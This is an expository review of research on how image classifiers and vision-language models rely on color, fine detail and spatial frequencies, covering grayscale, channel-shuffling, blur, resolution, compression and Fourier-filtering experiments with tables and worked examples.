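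Both studies used only 16 categories, and the losses are larger with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen (2021) tested networks on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. Removing the color lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 78.3% to 67.4%, a relative accuracy of 0.86. Older networks did worse, and AlexNet's relative accuracy was only 0.57. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that the accuracy of VGG-M, another early CNN, fell from 72.5% to 48.9% on a subset of ImageNet, a relative accuracy of 0.67.

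De and Pedersen's gray pictures differ from those in the other two studies. They set saturation to zero in the HSV (hue, saturation, value) color model, so each gray equals the pixel's largest channel value instead of its luminance. This change in brightness could cause part of the extra loss.

Averaging over classes can also make it hard to see that some depend heavily on color. If 50 equally accurate classes out of 1,000 lost all their accuracy and the others lost none, overall relative accuracy would still be 0.95. Burgert and colleagues therefore examined each ImageNet class separately. Grayscale conversion reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy at least as much as smoothing did in about 22% of the classes, and at least as much as the 6 × 6 shuffle did in about 6%.

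The classes that depended unusually strongly on color included sunglass, tank suit, ladle, coffeepot and chain. None of these has a characteristic color, as a lemon does. One possible reason is that ImageNet has separate classes for near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "coffeepot" and "teapot", and a slight change to the picture may be enough to change the model's answer from one to the other. De and Pedersen cite more intuitive results from a 2019 study by Buhrmester and colleagues, in which the color-dependent classes included deer, foxes and desert landscapes.

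### Missing channels and wrong hues

De and Pedersen made many other changes to the same photographs. The table gives accuracy for AlexNet, the ResNet and EfficientNet-B7, a large and more recent CNN.

| Change | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Only 64 colors per picture | 54.7% | 76.5% | 82.9% |
| Colors limited to those of newsprint | 38.4% | 71.6% | 81.3% |
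| Saturation set to zero (gray) | 32.6% | 67.4% | 79.7% |
| Hue set to zero (red) | 35.6% | 67.6% | 79.9% |
| Blue channel removed | 23.3% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Red channel removed | 12.8% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Green channel removed | 4.2% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Only the blue channel kept | 0.9% | 18.6% | 61.6% |

The ResNet did much worse without the green channel than without any color. A gray picture contains no more color information than one with two channels left, so the additional loss must come from something else. Darkness may be a cause, since green contributes most to luminance and blue least, and all six of the older networks lost most from removing green and least from removing blue. Preprocessing may be another. Standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts each channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a channel of zeros becomes about −2 at every pixel, which almost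 never happens in a photograph. Copying one channel into all three would avoid the color cast.

These networks were probably trained on some gray pictures. De and Pedersen left out the validation images that were already gray, which reduced the set from 50,000 to 49,101. If the training set has a similar share of gray photographs, about 1.8%, it contains more than 20,000 of them.

Better training can improve accuracy on one color test while barely changing it on another. "Noisy student" training, in which a network learns from another network's labels under added noise, raised the smallest EfficientNet's accuracy on blue-only pictures from 18.0% to 31.2%. Its accuracy on gray pictures barely changed, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The training evidently made the network more tolerant of color casts, but there is little sign that the network relied less on color.

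The networks' errors also suggest that they treat color as evidence for particular classes. Setting the hue to zero turns every colored pixel into a shade of red, and De and Pedersen found that networks then favored classes such as red wine, pomegranate and meat market. With only the blue channel, the networks classified many pictures as jellyfish or other underwater classes. Unfamiliar input could cause errors toward any class, but these errors followed the new color. De and Pedersen don't give counts for them, so it's hard to judge how common they were.

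### Birds, flowers and pets

Color matters much more when the classes differ mainly in color. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on each of six datasets, then tested it on ordinary pictures, gray pictures and pictures with the channels reordered as in the blanket example. The next table gives the results for 200 kinds of birds and 102 kinds of flowers. The last two rows are for networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and whose training images were changed.

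| Training | Birds: ordinary | Birds: gray | Birds: reordered | Flowers: ordinary | Flowers: gray | Flowers: reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Color jitter added | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Jitter and channel switching added | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

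The flower network trained from scratch kept less than a fifth of its accuracy in grayscale. The same architecture kept 70% of its accuracy on pet breeds and 91% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as airplane and cat. Three other CNN architectures showed a similar pattern across the datasets, so Singh and colleagues conclude that reliance on color depends more on the task than on the architecture.

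Networks trained without channel switching nearly always did worse on images with switched color channels than on grayscale images. This would be expected if the networks use color as evidence, because wrong colors are evidence against the right answer, while grayscale only removes the evidence from color. But the images with switched channels also differ more from the originals than the grayscale images do, according to the researchers' measure, which compares how often each brightness value occurs in each channel. The networks could therefore have done worse partly because these images were less familiar.

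The bird network trained with channel switching shows the opposite pattern. It kept 98% of its accuracy with reordered channels but only 64% in grayscale. It had learned to manage without the correct colors but apparently still needed color contrasts. After reordering, a yellow breast still differs in hue from the gray wing next to it, but in grayscale the two may look alike. Testing this network only with reordered channels would have made color seem almost irrelevant.

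Burgert and colleagues found that pretrained networks lost little accuracy on grayscale versions of five natural-image datasets, including flowers and pets. Singh's pretrained network, by contrast, lost a third of its accuracy on flowers and almost a fifth on pets. Burgert and colleagues used a larger network and fine-tuned it with a very low learning rate, which limits how much each training step changes it. It may therefore have kept more of what it had learned from ImageNet. When they trained networks from scratch, they too found greater sensitivity to the loss of color.

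### Color jitter during training

Many training recipes include color jitter, so a network may do well on a color test because it was trained on similar images. In Singh's experiments, jitter raised accuracy on gray flowers by 14 points without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones. The network evidently became better at recognizing flowers without color, but it may still rely on color when it is present. Some recipes turn a random share of the training images gray. A network could then learn to use outlines in gray images and still rely on color in the rest. A test with wrong colors might reveal this, but a grayscale test would not.

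Color jitter is even less informative if the network was trained with the same range of changes. High accuracy then shows only that the training worked within that range. Jitter also shifts the colors of the whole image in the same way, so a red berry usually still differs in hue from the leaves around it. A network can keep relying on that difference without identifying either color.

Jitter often produces colors that no camera would. A more realistic change is a white-balance error, in which the camera misjudges the color of the light and tints the whole picture. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, trained networks on images with simulated white-balance errors, which improved results on two datasets of small photographs and one of labeled scenes. For a network that will work with ordinary cameras, white-balance errors are probably a better test of tolerance than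 arbitrary jitter.

### Medical and satellite images

In the cross-field comparison by Burgert and colleagues, converting images to grayscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. Color can carry diagnostic information in skin lesions, and in tissue slides it comes from stains that make different structures visible. Accuracy also fell noticeably on satellite and aerial images, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that color correlates strongly with types of land cover such as water and vegetation.

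One medical dataset, ChestMNIST, serves as a control because its chest X-rays are already gray. Each pixel's three values are equal and the luminance weights add up to 1, so the conversion leaves the images unchanged. The network didn't lose accuracy on them, which rules out an error in the test procedure that would lower every network's score. This doesn't show that the other networks relied on color. They had trained from scratch on color images without color jitter, so gray images were unfamiliar to them as well as less informative.

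For most datasets, channel shuffling gave results similar to grayscale. But the skin-lesion network lost more performance from shuffled channels than from grayscale, as Singh's networks usually did. A clinic that tested the network only in grayscale could underestimate the harm from a camera that records the wrong colors.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words, so an experimenter can test whether recoloring the picture changes answers to questions that have nothing to do with color. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 32 models with 493 pictures. It recolored each picture nine ways, rotating the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated region. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original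 and all nine recolored versions.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered all ten versions correctly for 46.2% of the pictures, and the best model, InternVL2.5-78B, did so for 86.2%. Part of GPT-4o's low score may come from inconsistent answers instead of sensitivity to color. A model that answers each version correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only 46% of the pictures, even if color had no effect on it. GPT-4o's score also rose to 69.9% when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Comparing its accuracy on the originals with its average accuracy on the recolored versions would better separate the two causes.

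Like channel shuffling, hue rotation can change luminance. A 180-degree rotation, for example, turns pure yellow into pure blue, which is much darker.

Liang and colleagues also converted the pictures for their color-related tasks to grayscale. Accuracy fell on most tasks, as expected for questions about color. But most of the models did better without color on camouflaged animals and color illusions. The researchers attribute this to color being misleading in these pictures. An animal with the same color as its surroundings may be easier to find by its outline or texture. If so, a gain in accuracy after removing color is also evidence that the model had been using color.

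## Blur, lower resolution and compression

Hairs, pores and thin lines disappear from a photograph when the camera is out of focus, the subject is far away, or software compresses the file too much. Researchers imitate these conditions with Gaussian blur, lower resolution and JPEG compression to test whether a model relies on fine detail. They can increase the strength of each transformation step by step and plot accuracy against it in what is called a severity curve.

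Gaussian blur fades fine patterns smoothly, downsampling can turn them into false coarse ones, and JPEG compression adds block edges and coarsens color. A model's accuracy can therefore change quite differently under each degradation as it gets stronger.

### Reading a severity curve

In an early study, *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) measured the accuracy of four CNNs, including VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, at several levels of blur and JPEG compression. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. All four networks lost a lot of accuracy even under moderate blur, but JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below about 10 out of 100. In one example, VGG-16 mistook a Persian cat for a toy poodle after a blur of σ = 2 pixels but still recognized it after JPEG compression. Dodge and Karam suggested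 that the networks might rely on textures that blur removes.

Converting σ into spatial frequency helps show what a bend in a blur curve means. According to the blur formula given earlier, blurring halves the amplitude of a pattern with about 42/σ cycles across a 224-pixel image.

| Blur width σ | Frequency at half amplitude | One repetition every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 42 cycles per image | 5 pixels |
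| 2 pixels | 21 cycles per image | 11 pixels |
| 4 pixels | 10 cycles per image | 21 pixels |
| 8 pixels | 5 cycles per image | 43 pixels |

Suppose a network's accuracy stays flat up to σ = 2 and then drops. Blur at σ = 2 almost erases patterns that repeat every 4 pixels, so the network doesn't need them to classify these images. It may still use them when they are present. The toy cat-and-dog classifier, for example, gives texture more weight than shape, yet its accuracy would stay flat while blur removed the texture.

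A flat stretch also applies only to the task tested. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) smoothed away fine detail while keeping strong edges, then measured how similar the images were to the originals. Sketches scored 0.999 out of 1 and photographs of dogs 0.699. They also compared a standard network with one whose filters sample a wider area, a change meant to favor shape. The second network did 3.1 percentage points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. A network that tolerates blur when it sorts dogs from cars may still need fine detail to tell one breed from another.

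Where an accuracy curve bends depends partly on the scale of the horizontal axis. In LibJPEG, the software that Dodge and Karam used, halving the quality number below 50 roughly doubles the size of the rounding steps, up to a limit. Moving from quality 20 to 10 is a much larger change than moving from 90 to 80, and this numbering causes some of the sudden fall in accuracy at low quality.

The slope can also mislead. A blur of fixed width removes more detail when the cat is small in the frame, so the network may fail abruptly on each photograph but at a different σ. Averaging over thousands of photographs turns these abrupt failures into a gentle curve.

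### Training on blurred images

A network's blur curve depends heavily on whether its training included blurred images. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) compared versions of AlexNet trained on about 40,000 photographs from 16 everyday classes. One version was trained only on sharp images, another only on images blurred with σ = 4, and a third on an even mixture. A fourth was trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later, imitating the way infants' eyesight improves. For comparison, 170 people classified sharp, blurred and filtered versions of the test photographs.

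The network trained only on sharp images lost accuracy quickly as blur increased, while the one trained only on blurred images did well only near σ = 4. Training on a mix of sharp and blurred images gave an accuracy curve close to that of people. Moving from blurred to sharp images during training helped very little, perhaps because the network forgot how to use coarse features in the final stage, when every image was sharp.

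Mixed training could have produced this curve by teaching the network either separate features for sharp and blurred images or features that both share. With separate features, the network could still rely on fine detail whenever an image contained it. Yoshihara and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for sharp and blurred versions of the same photograph. In the network trained on sharp images, the activity for the two versions became less similar from one convolutional layer to the next, but after mixed training it stayed similar. This suggests that mixed training taught the network shared features and so reduced its reliance on fine detail.

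However, the tolerance partly depended on which classes the network had seen blurred. When the researchers left blurred images of eight classes out of the mixed training, the network recognized only 5% of blurred images from those classes, less than the 6.25% expected from guessing. It recognized 87% of blurred images from the other eight classes. Since every blurred training image came from these other eight, the network may have learned to treat blur itself as evidence for them.

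In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight CNN architectures on grayscale images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For strong-blur training, equal shares of the images had a blur of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. Weak-blur training imitated how often people see objects out of focus, so 69.4% of the images were sharp and most of the rest had σ = 1. The researchers then showed the networks striped patterns of different widths. Units in the networks trained on sharp images responded most to the finest stripes, and units in the strong-blur networks responded most to the broadest.

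The two studies disagree about how much blur training increases the preference for shape. On cue-conflict images, Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks had an average shape bias of over 60%. Yoshihara and colleagues found only a slight increase after mixed training, and almost none in networks trained on 1,000 classes. The amount of blur is a plausible reason for the difference, since four fifths of the images in the strong-blur training were blurred, some with twice the largest σ that Yoshihara and colleagues used. Poorer recognition of texture may also contribute. Among the four versions of AlexNet, the one trained only on blurred images had the highest shape bias, but it was also clearly worse at classifying stylized images.

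Mixed training also did not lead the networks to use the overall arrangement of an object. When gray squares covered alternate tiles of a picture, people lost little accuracy. The networks lost much more, and those trained with blur did no better than those trained without it.

Training on blurred images also helps with some other kinds of corruption. Jang and Tong tested their networks on 19 kinds and found a significant improvement for 14. Training with strong blur made the networks more tolerant of JPEG compression, pixelation and random noise, but not of fog, snow or low contrast. If a network's accuracy stays steady as JPEG compression increases, the cause may therefore be blurred training images, even if the network was never trained on compressed ones.

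### Smaller images also contain smaller objects

The simplest resolution test is to give the network a smaller image, which shrinks the objects as well as removing detail. A cat that is 128 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image is about 37 pixels wide when the image is shrunk to 64 pixels. A CNN's filters don't adjust to object size, so the network has to learn from its training images to recognize objects at different sizes.

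Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) measured how large this problem is in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. They trained a separate ResNet-50 at each of several image sizes and tested each network at many sizes. The table gives the networks' ImageNet accuracy.

| Size of test image | Trained at 64 pixels | Trained at 128 pixels | Trained at 224 pixels | Trained at 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
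| 64 pixels | 63.2% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 12.6% |
| 128 pixels | 68.2% | 73.3% | 65.4% | 48.0% |
| 224 pixels | 55.3% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| 288 pixels | 42.4% | 73.8% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| 448 pixels | 13.0% | 65.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

The network trained at 224 pixels falls from 77.0% to 29.4% accuracy on 64-pixel images. This drop may not mean that it relies strongly on fine detail. The small images still contain much of the information needed, since the network trained at 64 pixels classifies 63.2% of them correctly. Object size can also affect accuracy when no detail is missing. The 64-pixel network's accuracy falls to 13.0% on 448-pixel images, which contain far more detail but show objects that are, on average, more than five times as wide as those in its training images.

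Part of the loss comes from the last stage of the network. ResNet-50 averages its final activity over a grid of 7 × 7 positions for a 224-pixel image but only 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel one. With fewer positions, more of the averages are exactly zero (29.8% instead of 0.5%), and the classifier receives values unlike those it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues retrained only the final layers at 64 pixels, which raised accuracy on the small images from 29.4% to 41.7%. This removed about a quarter of the apparent effect of low resolution without changing the earlier filters, which pick up the detail.

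The table contains another oddity. The network trained at 224 pixels does best at 288. The reason is the random cropping in ordinary training, which enlarges part of a photograph to fill the whole input. Let c be the side of the crop as a fraction of the side of a square photograph. For any object,

size in test / size in training = c × (side of the resized test photograph) / (side of the training image)

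The usual test procedure resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224. With c = 0.5, an object appears in the test at 0.5 × 256/224, or about 0.57, times its size in training. Averaged over the usual range of crops, the ratio is about 0.80. Larger test images make up for this, and the best size in the table is close to 224/0.80 = 280 pixels. When the researchers trained with crops of a fixed size instead, most of the advantage of larger test images disappeared, as expected if it came from correcting the difference in object size.

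The standard control is to shrink the image and then enlarge it to its original size. The fine detail stays lost, but the cat is 128 pixels wide again, and the network's last stage averages over its usual 7 × 7 grid. The image then differs from the original mainly in its lost detail, along with any aliasing and the unfamiliar smoothness of an enlarged image. Without this control, the choice of sizes can create bends in the accuracy curve that aren't caused by lost detail. Touvron and colleagues changed the test size one pixel at a time and saw accuracy drop at multiples of 32, where the network's final grid changes size.

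### Low resolution in vision-language encoders

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) used this control on 66 vision-language encoders from ten model families, including CLIP and SigLIP. They shrank the images in 15 datasets to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels, then enlarged them to each model's usual input size. The models then chose the class whose description, such as "a photo of a cat", best matched the image.

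Average accuracy held up at 64 pixels and fell at lower resolutions. On a 224-pixel grid, the models therefore did not need patterns that repeat more often than every 7 pixels. The ResNet-50 that received 64-pixel images directly kept only 38% of its accuracy. The models differ in many ways, so the control can't account for the whole difference, but the comparison shows that putting both results on the same curve would be misleading.

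Larger models kept more of their accuracy. Models built for 336-pixel input usually kept less than similar ones built for 224 pixels, probably because the small image had to be enlarged more. An experimenter who overlooked this could mistake an effect of interpolation for greater reliance on detail.

Average scores hid differences between datasets. The ranking of the 66 models by average robustness at 16 pixels was almost the same as their ranking on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.99. The average ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Tests on everyday photographs therefore give little guidance on which model to choose for low-resolution satellite images.

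Pathak and colleagues also found that relative accuracy could make a poor model look robust. One small model labeled 2.7% of aircraft photographs correctly at full resolution and 1% at 16 pixels, where guessing would also give 1%. Its relative accuracy was 0.37, among the highest for that dataset, although it had lost everything it knew. To correct this, they multiply relative accuracy by

1 − exp(−200 E²)

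where E is the accuracy on the originals minus chance. Here E is 0.017, so the factor is about 0.06 and the score drops to 0.02. The factor is close to 1 for any model that starts well above chance, so it doesn't help if such a model falls to guessing. A two-class model that drops from 95% to 50% would keep its score of 0.53, whereas the chance-corrected formula introduced earlier gives 0.

### JPEG and newer forms of compression

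Vision-language models that answer in words do harder tasks than naming an object, such as reading small print. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on more than a million compressed images. They compared eleven codecs, or methods for compressing and reconstructing an image. Some are neural networks trained to reproduce the original pixels. Others are generative codecs, which fill in plausible detail where the compressed file has too little information.

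The table shows the average change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score relative to uncompressed images. SEEDBench contains general questions about pictures, and OCRBench, which is scored out of 1,000, tests how well a model reads text.

| Codec | Type | SEEDBench | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Traditional | −18.0 | −335 |
| ELIC | Neural, trained on pixels | −4.0 | −87 |
| RDEIC | Generative | −2.2 | −400 |
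| StableCodec | Generative | −4.5 | −662 |

RDEIC lowered the general score least, but it was worse than JPEG for reading text. This is probably because it invents detail, which can leave fur looking like fur but turn one letter into another. "Compression" is therefore too broad a name for a test of fine detail, because some codecs remove detail and others replace it with invented detail.

Compression didn't consistently hurt larger models less, although Pathak and colleagues found that larger encoders were more robust to low resolution. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result refutes the other. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that improved performance on compressed images by 10% to 30%. The add-on can't restore information the codec destroyed, so some of the original drop in performance must have come from the models' difficulty with compressed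 images rather than from missing detail.

Even compression that people can hardly see can change how models rank on a sensitive task. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared vision-language models at a default JPEG setting and at qualities of 70, 80 and 90. The ranking shifted considerably on questions about marked points in a picture, but on MME, a general test, only one pair among nine models changed places. If a model's score on a general test barely changes with JPEG quality, that is therefore weak evidence that its score will hold on tasks that depend on small marks.

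### When a model survives blur but fails under compression

The networks in the 2016 study failed under blur that looked moderate but tolerated fairly heavy JPEG compression. A network can also tolerate blur and fail under JPEG compression, because JPEG removes faint patterns even if they are broad.

Suppose a classifier separates striped gray cats from plain ones using only the soft vertical bands on their flanks. The bands repeat every 16 pixels, and their brightness varies by 3 gray levels above and below the average. The classifier labels a cat "striped" if this amplitude is greater than 1. Half of the cats are striped, and plain cats always have an amplitude of 0.

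Blur multiplies the amplitude by the factor given earlier, which is 0.73 for σ = 2. JPEG works on blocks of 8 pixels, so each block contains half a wave. If the lightest and darkest lines fall on the borders between blocks, JPEG represents the bands with a coefficient of about 5.66 times the amplitude of 3, or 17. It rounds this coefficient to the nearest multiple of 11 at quality 50, 28 at quality 20 and 55 at quality 10. At quality 10, 17/55 is about 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the bands vanish.

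| Change | Amplitude of the bands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 100% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Blur, σ = 4 | 0.9 | 50% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 3.9 | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 4.9 | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 0 | 50% |

The classifier does not rely on fine detail, since it makes no mistakes at σ = 2, a blur that nearly eliminates patterns of 4 pixels. An experimenter who tried only JPEG might conclude otherwise, but the classifier fails under JPEG because the bands are faint. JPEG's rounding also makes the bands stronger at qualities 50 and 20 than in the original, so whether compression weakens or strengthens them depends on the quality setting.

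With a real model, nobody knows the rule in advance, so the same two results could have several explanations. The model might depend on faint shading, as here, or on small differences in color. The block edges might also confuse it without removing anything it needs. Reducing the contrast of the original photographs would test whether the model depends on faint shading. To test for color, an experimenter could convert the photographs to grayscale before compressing them and compare the results with those for uncompressed grayscale versions. If accuracy still collapses, coarser color can't be the whole cause. To test the effect of the block edges, the experimenter could copy only the edges onto the original photographs, as Burgert and colleagues did with the grid lines from patch shuffling.

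## Filtering by spatial frequency

Blur, shrinking and JPEG compression mainly affect fine detail. A Fourier filter can remove any range of spatial frequencies, coarse or fine, so an experimenter can test which ones a network needs. Some early results suggested that networks rely on high frequencies that people can barely see. Later studies differ on which frequencies matter most, partly because they divide the spectrum differently and partly because some remove frequencies while others add noise to them.

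### Removing a band or adding noise to it

In a removal test, the experimenter deletes one band of frequencies from the image to measure how much the model's accuracy depends on the information in that band. In a noise test, the experimenter keeps the complete image and adds random patterns confined to one band to measure how easily interference in that band changes the model's answer.

The two tests can give conflicting results for the same classifier. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a strong low-frequency pattern and a faint high-frequency one. The low and high patterns have values of +10 and +0.5 for cats, and −10 and −0.5 for dogs. The classifier computes low + 3 × high and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. The noise adds or subtracts 5, each half the time.

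| Test | Score for a cat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +11.5 | 100% |
| High pattern removed | +10 | 100% |
| Low pattern removed | +1.5 | 100% |
| Noise in the low band | +16.5 or +6.5 | 100% |
| Noise in the high band | +26.5 or −3.5 | 50% |

The classifier works without the high band, but adding noise to that band lowers its accuracy to chance. The noise is ten times as strong as the faint pattern it covers, and the classifier multiplies both by 3. High sensitivity to noise in a band is therefore weak evidence that a network needs the information there.

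### Why bands of equal width are not equal tests

In natural images, high-frequency patterns are much fainter than low-frequency ones. Brightness changes slowly across most surfaces and jumps only at edges, and even a sharp edge contains less energy at higher frequencies. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, give the usual approximation for the power P of a wave pattern with frequency f:

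P(f) ∝ 1 / f^(2−η)

Here η is a small number that varies with the type of image. If η is 0, a pattern with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the power. There are also more patterns at higher frequencies, because waves can run in more distinct directions. Their number in a thin ring of the spectrum grows in proportion to f, so the total energy between frequencies f₁ and f₂ is proportional to

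∫ (1/f²) × 2πf df = 2π ln(f₂/f₁)

Every octave, or doubling of frequency, then contains the same energy, so the range from 7 to 14 cycles per image has as much as the range from 56 to 112. Bands of equal width contain very different amounts of energy, as this calculation for a 224-pixel image shows. The calculation leaves out the average brightness and the corners of the spectrum.

| Band, in cycles per image | Share of wave patterns | Share of energy |
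|---|---|---|
| 1–28 | 6% | 71% |
| 28–56 | 19% | 15% |
| 56–84 | 31% | 9% |
| 84–112 | 44% | 6% |

Removing the lowest band deletes almost twelve times as much energy as removing the highest, so a larger loss of accuracy wouldn't prove that the model relies more on low frequencies. Noise tests have the opposite problem because, in natural images, a pattern at 80 cycles per image has about a tenth of the amplitude of one at 8, so noise of fixed strength is about ten times stronger relative to it.

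Frequency bands one octave wide have equal energy, but they don't necessarily carry equal information about the class. Jiang and colleagues raised the same problem with comparing a blur to a distortion of shape.

### Networks tested on filtered photographs

Jo and Bengio wanted to know whether CNNs learn what objects look like or only the statistics of their training images. They made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The low-pass version kept frequencies up to 11 cycles per image, about 37% of all wave patterns. For the other version, they used a random mask that deleted each pattern with a probability of 10%, with the same mask for every image. They judged by eye that the objects were still easy to recognize, but didn't test this with people.

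They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the error rates.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Low-pass | Randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Low-pass filtering raised the ordinary network's error rate by 18 percentage points. Missing information explains only about 2 of those points, since a network trained on low-pass images had an error rate of 7.1%. The ordinary network may have relied on the deleted frequencies, or the filtered images may have been unfamiliar to it. Unfamiliarity probably contributed, because the random mask doubled the error rate even though it deleted only a tenth of the patterns, scattered across the spectrum.

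A 92-layer network gave similar results, as did an experiment with photographs of house numbers. In the house-number experiment, the low-pass filter kept only about 6% of the wave patterns, and the error rate of the network trained on ordinary images rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks do best on images with the same frequency content as their training images. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio suspect that the network learned only to tolerate these particular filters and did not learn any concepts.

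### A map of errors over frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs to see how much information different frequencies contain. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass images that looked like blobs of color, and about 50% on high-pass images in which people could see almost nothing. With a milder filter, which kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image in each direction, a ResNet-50 reached 70.8%, compared with 76.2% for a network trained and tested on full images. Both low and high frequencies therefore contain class information, but these results don't show which frequencies a network trained on full images uses.

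Yin and colleagues built an error map to find out which frequencies an ordinary network is sensitive to. They scaled a single wave pattern to a fixed strength and added it to or subtracted it from each color channel of every test image. The network's error rate on these images set the color of one point on the map, and they repeated this with other wave patterns to fill in the rest. The lowest frequencies are at the center of the map, and a point's direction from the center shows the direction of its wave.

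The strength of a wave was its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. For ImageNet the norm was 15.7, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Over 224 × 224 pixels, this norm corresponds to a typical change of 0.07 per pixel, or about 18 of the 255 brightness steps.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on the map, and some waves cut its accuracy below 30%. Training with random noise made the network more tolerant at higher frequencies and less tolerant at the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

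Part of this pattern comes from using waves of the same strength at every frequency. Relative to the photograph's own content, such a wave is about ten times as strong at 30 cycles per image as at 3. The map would therefore show more errors at higher frequencies even for a network that tolerated the same relative disturbance at every frequency. The "high" frequencies are also only relatively high. The published ImageNet maps extend to only 31 cycles per image in each direction, and a wave at that frequency repeats about every 7 pixels, which is still fairly coarse.

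In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with random noise that had the same average spectrum as simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog and noise can change the same frequencies by the same amount and still look quite different, because the spectrum doesn't specify how the waves line up.

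### High frequencies that people can barely see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave the best-known examples of networks using detail that people overlook. They split CIFAR-10 images into two parts, one with frequencies up to 12 cycles per image and one with the rest. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original to a person, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, which looked meaningless.

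These examples prove that a network can classify some images from such detail, but because the researchers selected them, they don't show how often this happens. A second experiment makes low frequencies look more useful. The researchers trained networks on only one part of each image, then tested them on complete images.

| Cutoff, in cycles per image | Trained on lower frequencies | Trained on higher frequencies |
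|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The networks trained on high frequencies fitted their training images well, but what they learned was almost useless on complete images, which also contain strong low frequencies that these networks had never seen. High frequencies do contain class information, since Yin and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy on ImageNet when the training and test images were both high-pass.

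Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested an object detector, a network that locates and names each object in a scene. Its score (mean average precision) fell from 35.6% to 27.5% with only low frequencies and to 10.7% with only high ones. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it detected some objects better from the low-frequency version than from the original. The researchers saw no obvious reason for this. Any change to so many images would probably improve some detections by chance, and a comparison with other mild changes would show whether low-pass filtering helped more than they did.

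According to the power law above, the cutoff used for the eight examples puts nearly nine tenths of an image's energy in the low-frequency part. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) divided the spectrum differently in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. According to Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, they found that classifiers favored middle to high frequencies and argued that the importance of a frequency depends on the data. But Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) concluded in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* that CNNs use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. They also found that a dataset's energy distribution mainly affects which frequencies a network learns first, and that how well the network can use a frequency to separate the classes depends more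 on how consistent that frequency is within each class.

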